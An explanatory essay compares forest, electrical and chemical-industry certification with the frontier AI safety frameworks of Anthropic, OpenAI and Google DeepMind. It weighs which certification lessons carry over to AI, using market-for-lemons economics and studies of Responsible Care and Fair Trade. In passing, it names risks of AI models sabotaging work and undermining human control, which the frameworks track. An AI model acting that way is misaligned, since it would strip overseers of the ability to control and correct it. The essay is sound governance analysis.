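# How product certification differs from frontier AI safety frameworks, and which of its lessons carry over

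## How product certificates and frontier safety frameworks work

In certification, a body other than the producer states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. Most people know it from the small logos on coffee packets, reams of paper and power adapters. A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer states which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will apply when they appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

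AI companies wrote their own frontier safety frameworks, and people who want someone else to check them often cite product certification as a precedent. Private certifiers have inspected forests, farms and factories for decades, often when no law required the owners to let them in. How good the precedent is depends on how each system works.

### One forest certificate, from standard to shelf

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which writes the standard, is a membership organisation that environmental groups, timber businesses and community representatives founded in 1993. Its members vote in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a third of the votes, so timber companies cannot pass a rule on their own. The standard starts from ten principles on matters such as workers' rights, the rights of Indigenous peoples and the protection of rare habitats. National groups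 then turn the principles into indicators that an auditor can check in the forest, such as how wide a strip of trees loggers must leave along a stream.

A company that wants an FSC certificate for a forest it manages hires a certification body, such as SGS or Soil Association Certification, rather than applying to the FSC. The company pays for the audit itself. The certifier must in turn be accredited, which means that another organization approves and supervises it. In the FSC system, Assurance Services International does this. Its assessors examine certifiers' offices and observe some of their audits in person.

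The auditors read the management plan, visit a sample of the logging sites, and interview workers, contractors and neighbours. They are applying a process standard, which covers how something is made rather than the properties of the finished product. A spruce plank from a well-run forest looks and behaves like one from a badly run forest, and no test at the sawmill will show how the loggers treated the stream. Economists call the way the forest was run a credence quality, a property that a buyer cannot judge even after using the product.

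Audits usually find some departures from the standard. The certifier records each one as a minor or major nonconformity and asks for corrective action, normally within a year for a minor one and three months for a major one. It cannot issue a certificate while a major nonconformity is unresolved, and it suspends an existing certificate if the company misses the deadline. A certificate lasts five years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year, and the certifier publishes a summary of its findings.

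After leaving a certified forest, the wood passes through a sawmill, a panel maker and a furniture factory, any of which could mix it with timber from elsewhere. A chain of custody is the set of records that links a labelled product to the certified place or process it came from. Every business that takes ownership of the wood and wants to pass on the FSC claim needs its own chain-of-custody certificate, with its own audits. The factory may then label the furniture "FSC 100%", "FSC Recycled" or "FSC Mix". "FSC Mix" permits some "controlled" wood, which comes from uncertified forests but which companies have screened for the worst sources, such as illegal logging. Anyone can use the licence code on the label to look up its holder.

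A shop that sells a finished, FSC-labelled table doesn't need a chain-of-custody certificate. But large retailers often require certified wood in their buying policies, so a forest company that loses its certificate can also lose customers. Much of the scheme's force comes from these requirements, because the FSC cannot fine anyone for cutting down trees.

### Marks that rest on testing the product

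The UL mark on a toaster is named after Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment for fire risk in Chicago in 1894. Today a nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes the safety standards. Its technical committees include manufacturers, regulators and users. A separate company, UL Solutions, does the testing. Its engineers overload and overheat sample toasters and check them for exposed live parts. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may use the mark, and inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the toasters being made there match the ones that passed.

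This is a product standard, and the evidence that a toaster meets it comes from the toaster itself. American workplace law also bars employers from using many kinds of electrical equipment unless a recognised laboratory has approved it, and the federal safety agency OSHA decides which laboratories to recognise. Local electrical inspectors often require a certification mark as well.

The remaining type is the organisation standard. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI. An auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The certificate covers only the management system, so a certified company can still make a poor product.

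Frontier safety frameworks combine three types of requirement: tests of a finished model, rules about how the company trains and guards it, and rules about who inside the company makes decisions.

### One framework, step by step

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. In early November the company was considering a further update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research and development. Automated research and development is the best example, because Anthropic went through most of the steps in public in the autumn of 2026.

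The first step is a capability threshold, which Anthropic will consider met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration.

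Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, and because progress compounds, the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the pace, the gain in one year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the pace also differs from doubling each researcher's productivity, since twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress.

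The next step is evaluation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which its staff describe test results, safeguards and their judgement of the remaining risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the August 2026 report and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that an early-warning threshold had already been crossed.

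Anthropic answered within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that this model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In an amended share prospectus filed on 10 November, it announced that the company had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true. The definition allows this because it includes the word "expects". Electrical testing has no equivalent, since UL does not fail a product because of what the manufacturer is likely to build next.

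The third step is the safeguard, for which the policy has two lists. One is Anthropic's plan for itself, which includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work (an "eyes on everything" state), systematic study of how Claude behaves, and in-house attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic set the last of these goals itself and also marked it as done. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties for biological-weapons filters.

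The other list, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, is much more demanding. Under it, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed team nor a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in its original policy to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. That promise now depends partly on where its competitors stand.

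At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to train or release a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

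According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the blog post announcing the wait. Version 3.4 of the policy includes no such wait, so Anthropic adopted it by choice and could presumably drop it.

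In the last step, Anthropic publishes the Risk Report with sensitive material removed and discloses that it has removed some. It must obtain a full outside review only if it concludes that a model in the report has crossed the automated-research threshold and if the redactions are serious enough to stop a reader from judging the report's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. By contrast, an auditor visits every FSC certificate holder each year, regardless of how the holder rates its own performance.

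### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same structure but uses different names. The second version, of 15 April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reported that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible to be tracked. Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and it also needs them during development if the model reaches "Critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

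A company does not need to be certain that a model has dangerous capabilities before it acts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 text may soon change.

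Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people), the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The company runs "early warning" evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), which an internal governance body must approve before an external launch. For automated AI research, the 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment, which means using the system for work inside the company that developed it.

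### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC certificate | FSC members, in three chambers | An accredited certifier, which the forest company pays | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate; the FSC can end the trademark licence |
| UL mark | UL Standards & Engagement and its committees | UL Solutions, which the manufacturer pays | UL Solutions can withdraw the mark; regulators can act against unapproved equipment |
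| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and scaling officer propose; the board approves | Anthropic's staff, with some outside reviewers | Under the policy itself, only Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee | Under the framework itself, only OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Its own evaluators and governance bodies | Under the framework itself, only the company |

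Anthropic's record offers a small example of what can happen when the same people write and apply a rule. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. It may have had good reasons for the change, and it disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But a certified forest manager who missed a deadline would have to correct the fault, with no power to change the standard.

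In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether a company's claims are true or its practices meet a standard. The narrowest kind is a compliance review, which checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic has committed to commissioning one about once a year, limited to procedure. METR's work goes much further. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that six METR researchers now have access close to that of employees. Anthropic can demand certain redactions but cannot veto what they publish. However, METR has no certificate to withdraw if its researchers object to what they find.

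The last column of the table would be even emptier without legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission can also fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. But the document a company uses to comply with these laws can be separate from its better-known voluntary policy. Anthropic handles statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to Californian and European law. A company that breaks a commitment in its fuller voluntary policy therefore does not automatically break the law.

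Some reformers want a separation of roles closer to the FSC's. One proposal is for governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers, who would receive some legal benefit for being certified. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that includes testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies.

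Such proposals differ from forest certification in five ways. First, buyers cannot see the most serious hazards of an AI model, and much of the harm would be an externality, falling on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Second, only a handful of companies develop frontier models, while tens of thousands of businesses hold FSC certificates. Third, an AI developer can do dangerous things before it sells anything, during training or through internal deployment. Fourth, outsiders can check only a little of what happens inside an AI company. Fifth, certifiers mostly deal with chronic harm, which occurs often enough to count and compare from year to year. The worst AI outcomes are instead tail risks, which are small probabilities of very large harm, and there may be no past cases to study.

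## The lessons drawn from certification and what each depends on

People who cite forest or factory certification as a model for AI are usually making an argument with four premises, though they seldom spell them out:

1. A scheme changed how companies behaved.
2. It did so through a particular mechanism, such as the fear of losing a large customer.
3. That mechanism works only under certain conditions.
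4. Those conditions hold for frontier AI developers.

If all four are true, a similar scheme should change how AI developers behave. A failed scheme can also be a precedent. If it failed because some condition was missing, and AI lacks the same condition, a copy of it will probably fail too.

Even the first premise is hard to establish. Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members may have been cleaner or dirtier than their rivals before they joined. A simple comparison of members with non-members can't separate the effect of joining from these earlier differences.

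### When a difference matters

Any two industries differ somehow. AI models, unlike timber, can be copied and can help build their successors. But if every difference were enough to defeat a precedent, no industry could learn from another. The usual reply is that a difference counts only if it changes a condition that the mechanism needs. For example, software is intangible and timber is not, but that doesn't affect whether an auditor will go easy on a client who pays the bill.

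The same test applies to similarities. AI companies have brands, customers and published standards, as furniture companies do, but each similarity supports the argument only if the mechanism depends on it.

A difference that passes the test can prevent a lesson from carrying over at all. Retailers put pressure on forest owners by refusing to buy uncertified wood. If an AI developer keeps a model for its own research, customers cannot pressure it by refusing to buy that model, because the model is not for sale.

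Other differences weaken a lesson without invalidating it. For example, a forest auditor can ask to see almost any logging site. An auditor who sees only half of an AI company's records will miss more, but can still catch a false statement in that half.

Occasionally a difference between the two fields reverses a lesson. FSC certifiers publish summaries of their findings, and more detail generally gives neighbours and campaigners more to act on. In AI testing, publishing more becomes bad advice beyond a certain point, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would also help someone who wanted to repeat it.

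### Market demand

The first lesson people draw from certification is that market demand leads companies to seek it without legal compulsion. This depends on buyers who care about the certified property, can tell certified goods from the rest, and spend enough to make compliance worthwhile. In timber, that buyer is usually a large retailer, although some experiments suggest that individual shoppers will also pay extra for an ethical label.

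*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for governing AI through private standards, drawing mostly on precedents from computing. The paper calls this approach "second-best", meaning that it should be compared with regulation as governments actually practise it, not with an ideal regulator. It also argues that private standards have to win users on merit. For example, many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi took that role because it had better range and speed.

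However, Wi-Fi spread for a different reason than forest certification. A manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard makes laptops that cannot join the network, so ignoring the standard hurts the manufacturer itself. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, would cost companies money without any immediate benefit. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse seem similar. A filter that stops a model from discussing dangerous pathogens does little for most paying customers and may frustrate a few legitimate biologists. Wi-Fi is therefore a reasonable precedent for a common format in which developers describe their models, but a poor one for the costliest parts of a frontier safety framework.

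For costly standards, Mueller and Yoo rely on pressures other than market demand: the threat of regulation, existing liability law, and public anger at a company that picks a visibly weaker standard. These may well be enough in some cases, but they work only if someone outside the company can see what it is doing.

### Responsible Care and membership without sanctions

The second lesson is that membership achieves little if nobody can punish members who ignore the rules. The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry.

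In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Nash observed in a survey of such codes that trade associations tend to write them when the public thinks an industry lacks self-control, cannot be trusted or is inherently unsafe. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop reported versions of Responsible Care in 45 countries by 2000.

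The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes listed what companies had to organise, without setting results they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide the amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Every year each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but throughout the 1990s it expelled no one for failing to meet the codes.

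*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes two ways a self-regulation scheme without formal penalties could fail. Polluters might join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), or members might adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive work (moral hazard). The scheme might still work by embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers, creating new norms, or spreading useful techniques.

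To find out which effect was stronger, they used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by toxicity, because raw tonnage would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. Finally, they checked whether members' scores improved faster than other companies'.

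Members started out dirtier than their sector peers and, in the main comparison, improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year, when annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. In a second test, King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and other firms. The gap was then no longer distinguishable from zero, partly because so few firms joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

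The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half, but it was non-members, not members, that sped up their reductions after 1990. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Two other economists, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, thought the method had more serious problems. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they argued that the main comparison did not correct for companies choosing whether to join, and that the bias could run in either direction. They also distrusted the production figures behind the plant-size estimates. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

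A later study was designed to fix the first one's flaws by using reasons for joining Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant in question. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, for example, joining becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, a period when the average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, a worse result for the programme than the first study's. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana, which is debatable.

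Accidents are an exception. Over the same years, members' plants seem to have had between 0.66 and 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants than comparable plants, depending on the statistical method. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. Sharing good techniques may be enough when a company already wants the result. If so, AI developers might readily exchange advice on preventing theft of their models, but be slower to act on hazards that fall mainly on other people.

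This warning depends on members gaining something from belonging whether or not they perform, and on outsiders being unable to tell which members perform or do anything about it. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. A poor performer could hide more easily among 160 chemical companies than among a handful of famous AI developers, so adverse selection is less of a worry. Moral hazard is just as much of a worry, because frontier safety frameworks also let each company set its own targets. California's penalties, though limited, are a sanction that Responsible Care never had.

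### What happened when outside auditors arrived

A third lesson is that outside audits improve on self-declaration. Again the chemical industry is a useful test, because Responsible Care later added them.

King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to judge fairly and know enough to judge correctly. In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

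The evidence on emissions and accidents is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the new requirement had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. A conference version with a larger sample, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, had the same result.

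The null result is evidence against the simple claim that adding an auditor fixes a weak scheme, though it does not prove that the auditors were useless. The most likely reason for the result is that the auditors were certifying a management system. A company with excellent procedures for setting pollution targets could pass even if the targets it set were modest.

An audit improves on a company's own assurances only if the auditor examines the conduct that causes the harm, has reason to report it honestly, and can trigger some consequence. Experiments on how auditors are paid provide evidence about honest reporting. Anthropic's procedural compliance reviews could have the same problem as the chemical audits.

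Counting only differences in mechanism requires knowing what the mechanism is, and Responsible Care also suggests that people can be wrong about it. In 2000 outside verification seemed to be what the program was missing, but when the industry added it, nobody could detect much change. A precedent deserves less weight when people have only guessed at its mechanism, however similar the two industries look.

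### Private rules and the law

The last lesson is that companies and auditors can use a private scheme to find out which rules work before legislators make the good ones compulsory. Mueller and Yoo point out that private bodies can also revise their rules faster than legislators can. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, and had to rework the draft when ChatGPT became popular.

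Courts can adopt private rules too. According to Mueller and Yoo, a developer could offer its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not proof, that it had taken reasonable care, which they count as a reason for companies to adopt standards. King and Lenox described the same legal benefit as a form of insurance that attracts polluters. The harder a standard is to meet, the more likely Mueller and Yoo are to be right, and the easier it is, the more likely King and Lenox are. The difficulty of the standard therefore matters a good deal for proposals to give AI developers legal protection in return for certification.

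The lesson also depends on the private scheme not removing the political pressure for a law. Mueller and Yoo recommend private standards over regulation, but they expect the threat of regulation to keep those standards strict. This can work as long as the threat is believable. If companies persuade legislators that the voluntary scheme has solved the problem, the companies have little reason to keep it strict.

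In 2022 Auld, Casovan and colleagues described three pathways for the relationship between private schemes and states. In "oppose and fend off", private standards serve to keep the government out. In "engage and push", companies and campaigners work with governments to get their preferred standards into public policy. In "lead and inspire", they try to change how people understand the problem. These pathways are ideal types, and a real company may follow more than one.

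Auld and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Responsible AI Institute, thought that AI ethics standards were then on the "engage and push" path. This could favour the earliest standards, because later rules tend to build on existing ones. But they did not expect this to last, and predicted that changing demands, dramatic events and local adaptation would produce more private schemes of the other two kinds. Amodei's 2026 call for legislation on testing and auditing looks like "engage and push", but what that would mean in practice depends on the details of the bill.

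Fair Trade labels began as a way to get small farmers a better price. Working with supermarkets and big brands brought the labels to far more shoppers than specialist shops could reach, but it also seems to have weakened some standards and encouraged less demanding rival labels. In 2011 the main American certifier, Fair Trade USA, left the international system to certify coffee from large plantations. It said this would help hired workers, while critics saw a concession to big buyers.

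The lesson for AI is that developers should not have too much say over the standards that bind them, and that several competing certificates may be worse than one. The evidence for this is weak and comes from a very different business. It also doesn't show that developers should have no say, since they know the most about their own systems. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring each group of participants to agree to an AI standard, much as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) does with its three chambers. They note that under the usual definition of consensus, a body could in theory approve a standard even if most of its civil society members objected.

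They are less worried about competition between standard-setters. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and left to found the World Wide Web Consortium, which improved the web. But those developers had to use the standards they wrote. When a coffee brand moves to a laxer label, it saves money and the farmers bear the loss. An AI developer looking for a lenient certifier would be closer to the coffee brand.

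## Hazards that buyers neither see nor bear

People who doubt that certification could work for AI often conflate the claim that buyers cannot see the harm with the claim that they don't suffer it.

### What buyers can find out

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, and experience qualities, which she learns by using the product. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Her main power over the tuna company is to buy another brand next time.

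Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities to these. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. A patient who feels well afterwards cannot tell whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and he cannot have the operation again to compare surgeons.

An AI model has all three kinds of quality. A customer can look up its price and find out within a week whether it writes usable code, but will probably never find out how well the developer protects the model from theft.

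Hidden quality can ruin a market even when everyone in it would like to trade. Akerlof (1970) showed this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). In a dollar version of his example, used cars are worth anything from nothing to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers knew each car's quality, they would have good reason to buy every car.

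Only the owner knows how good a car is, so all cars sell at one price. At $10,000, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than that to them, and those cars are worth $5,000 to them on average. Buyers value the average car at $7,500, so they refuse to pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners withdraw the better cars, the average value to owners falls to $3,750, and buyers will pay only $5,625. The same thing happens at each lower price, until nobody sells anything.

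Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer recognise what to avoid next time. Both work best when the customer eventually discovers that the product was bad. She may never find out whether a product has a credence quality, and a careless company can claim it just as easily as a careful one. A certifier can check for that quality on her behalf. As Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) explain in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, certification in effect turns a credence quality into a search quality, because the shopper only has to look for the label.

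If anything, the fact that buyers can't see AI hazards is a reason to want a certifier. Forest certificates exist for the same reason.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes this positive case. It argues that AI is a market for lemons, in which a company that pays for safety teams and for outsiders to attack its systems cannot charge more for them, because its competitors use the same marketing language. Publishing more does not solve the problem, because a developer that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while one that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. The proposed remedy is independent certification of how AI systems perform in the real world. This is persuasive for qualities that buyers want and cannot check. However, the paper also calls for certified systems to be safe for everyone they affect,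 including the many people who are not buyers.

### Who bears the harm

A buyer who ends up with a lemon has to drive it himself, so he has a reason to pay more for a car certified as sound. Suppose instead that used cars differed only in the fumes they sent through a neighbour's window. An honest certificate would tell the buyer which cars were clean, but he might still buy a cheaper, dirtier one, since the fumes would affect his neighbour and he would have no reason of his own to pay more to prevent them.

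Hazards that fall mostly on people other than the buyer aren't unique to AI. A UL mark on a toaster mostly protects the household that owns it, while an FSC label on wood mostly protects people and wildlife far from the shop. AI products have both types of hazard. The customer suffers if a model leaks a company's files or invents a legal precedent, but nearly all the victims would be outsiders if a stranger used the same model to help make a biological weapon. Some customers would be victims too, but none could make themselves noticeably safer by choosing a different subscription.

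The size of the gap matters more than its existence, and an invented example shows how to measure it. Suppose a developer sells one million yearly subscriptions, each for one user, and a safeguard costs it $100 million a year. The added safety is worth $20 a year to each user, and the safeguard also spares outsiders an expected $2 billion of harm a year. The total benefit is $2.02 billion a year, about 20 times the cost, so society should clearly want the safeguard.

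But the safeguard costs $100 per seat, and a self-interested buyer will pay only $20 for it, or $20 million across all buyers. A perfect certificate could persuade buyers to pay that $20, but not the other $80, however large the benefit to outsiders. The $80 has to come from buyers who care about other people or from another payer.

AI has a partial advantage over timber, because much of the cost of a safeguard can be fixed, such as the salaries of a security team, and so falls per seat as sales grow. With five million seats, the same $100 million comes to $20 each, which buyers would pay in full out of self-interest. A forest owner has to leave trees standing beside every stream, so certifying more land costs more. Some AI safeguards also cost more as people use the model more, such as screening every conversation for misuse.

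Buyers may also want the capability that creates the hazard. Pollution from logging doesn't make a table more attractive to buyers, but a security team may choose a model because it is good at finding flaws in software, and a criminal could use that skill to break in. If a strict filter also blocked legitimate work worth $30 to the average user, the safeguard would be worth minus $10 to that user, and the gap would grow from $80 to $110 per seat. A public rating of filters would then help some customers, and any criminals, find the models with the weakest filters.

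That reverses the usual lesson about labels, but only for safeguards that get in customers' way. Customers would hardly notice better protection against theft of the model. Developers can also make safeguards less obstructive by checking who customers are and placing fewer restrictions on verified biologists.

### Whether shoppers pay for other people's benefit

Many people say in surveys that they would pay more for ethically produced goods. In a 2006 survey cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least an extra dollar a pound for Fair Trade coffee. But survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, so the researchers tested real shoppers in 26 stores of a New England supermarket chain.

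The experiments, in 2008 and 2009, used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees in the stores' self-service bins, a French Roast and a cheaper blend. For the label test, the economists matched similar stores in pairs and randomly chose which store in each pair would start with the Fair Trade label. Those stores put a two-inch Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks. The others used a label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name, in case shoppers respond to any new label. Then the stores swapped.

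Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher when they carried the Fair Trade label. This is good evidence that some shoppers care about people they will never meet, but it didn't test their generosity much, because the labelled coffee cost no more. Before the experiment, the chain had charged the same for these coffees as for similar uncertified ones, which seems to have been common among American coffee retailers.

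In a separate test, the stores raised both prices by a dollar a pound and told shoppers that the extra money supported Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast, which went from $11.99 to $12.99, held steady. Shoppers' responses to past promotions suggest that an 8% rise would normally have cut sales by about a third, though this estimate is imprecise and also consistent with a fall of about 13%. Sales of the cheaper blend, which went from $10.99 to $11.99, fell by about 30%. Some of its buyers seem to have switched to the only coffee still at $10.99.

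How encouraging this is for AI depends on the price of a seat. If a seat costs $1,000 a year, the missing $80 is an 8% premium, which the French Roast drinkers were apparently willing to pay. If it costs $240 a year, the premium is a third, far higher than any in the coffee experiment.

A developer might instead absorb the extra cost and hope to sell more. If a safety label raised sales by 10%, as a label did for coffee, our imaginary developer would gain 100,000 seats. Each would need to earn $800 a year in profit to cover the $80 million shortfall. That is conceivable for expensive business subscriptions but not for cheap personal ones. The extra sales would also shrink if competitors earned the same label.

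Divided demand is a bigger problem for AI than for coffee. Fair Trade farmers at the time received a premium of 20 cents a pound over the market price, so each pound sold did some good even if other shoppers ignored the label. The protection from an AI safeguard does not grow in proportion to sales. If a safety label persuades half of all customers to choose a guarded model, a person planning an attack will still choose an equally capable unguarded one, and outsiders may be little safer than before.

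### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose between AI systems of hidden quality. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for a correct answer.

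Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was helpful but imperfect because a third of the lemons scored well despite poor training data. One group, in the market with nine lemons, saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

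Showing the accuracy score had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. In each set of ten decisions, they earned about 36 more coins when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This is largely because seven of the eight systems with high scores were good in the market with three lemons, compared with only one of four in the market with nine.

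Full disclosure raised earnings much more, by about 91 coins per set compared with no disclosure. But these participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right nine times in ten. This cost them 147 coins on average, the value of about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that possible reasons are overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust. A reliable certificate may therefore win a careful developer fewer customers than economic theory predicts.

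The results support certifying quality that affects the buyer, at least when good systems aren't too rare. The experiment did not test harm to third parties, because a wrong answer hurt only the participant who had chosen the system. Quality meant accuracy and good data, not safety, and the imaginary sellers could not change their prices or products. To study harm to third parties, researchers would need to offer a system that earned its user extra coins but took coins from a stranger, then see whether a warning label changed anyone's choice.

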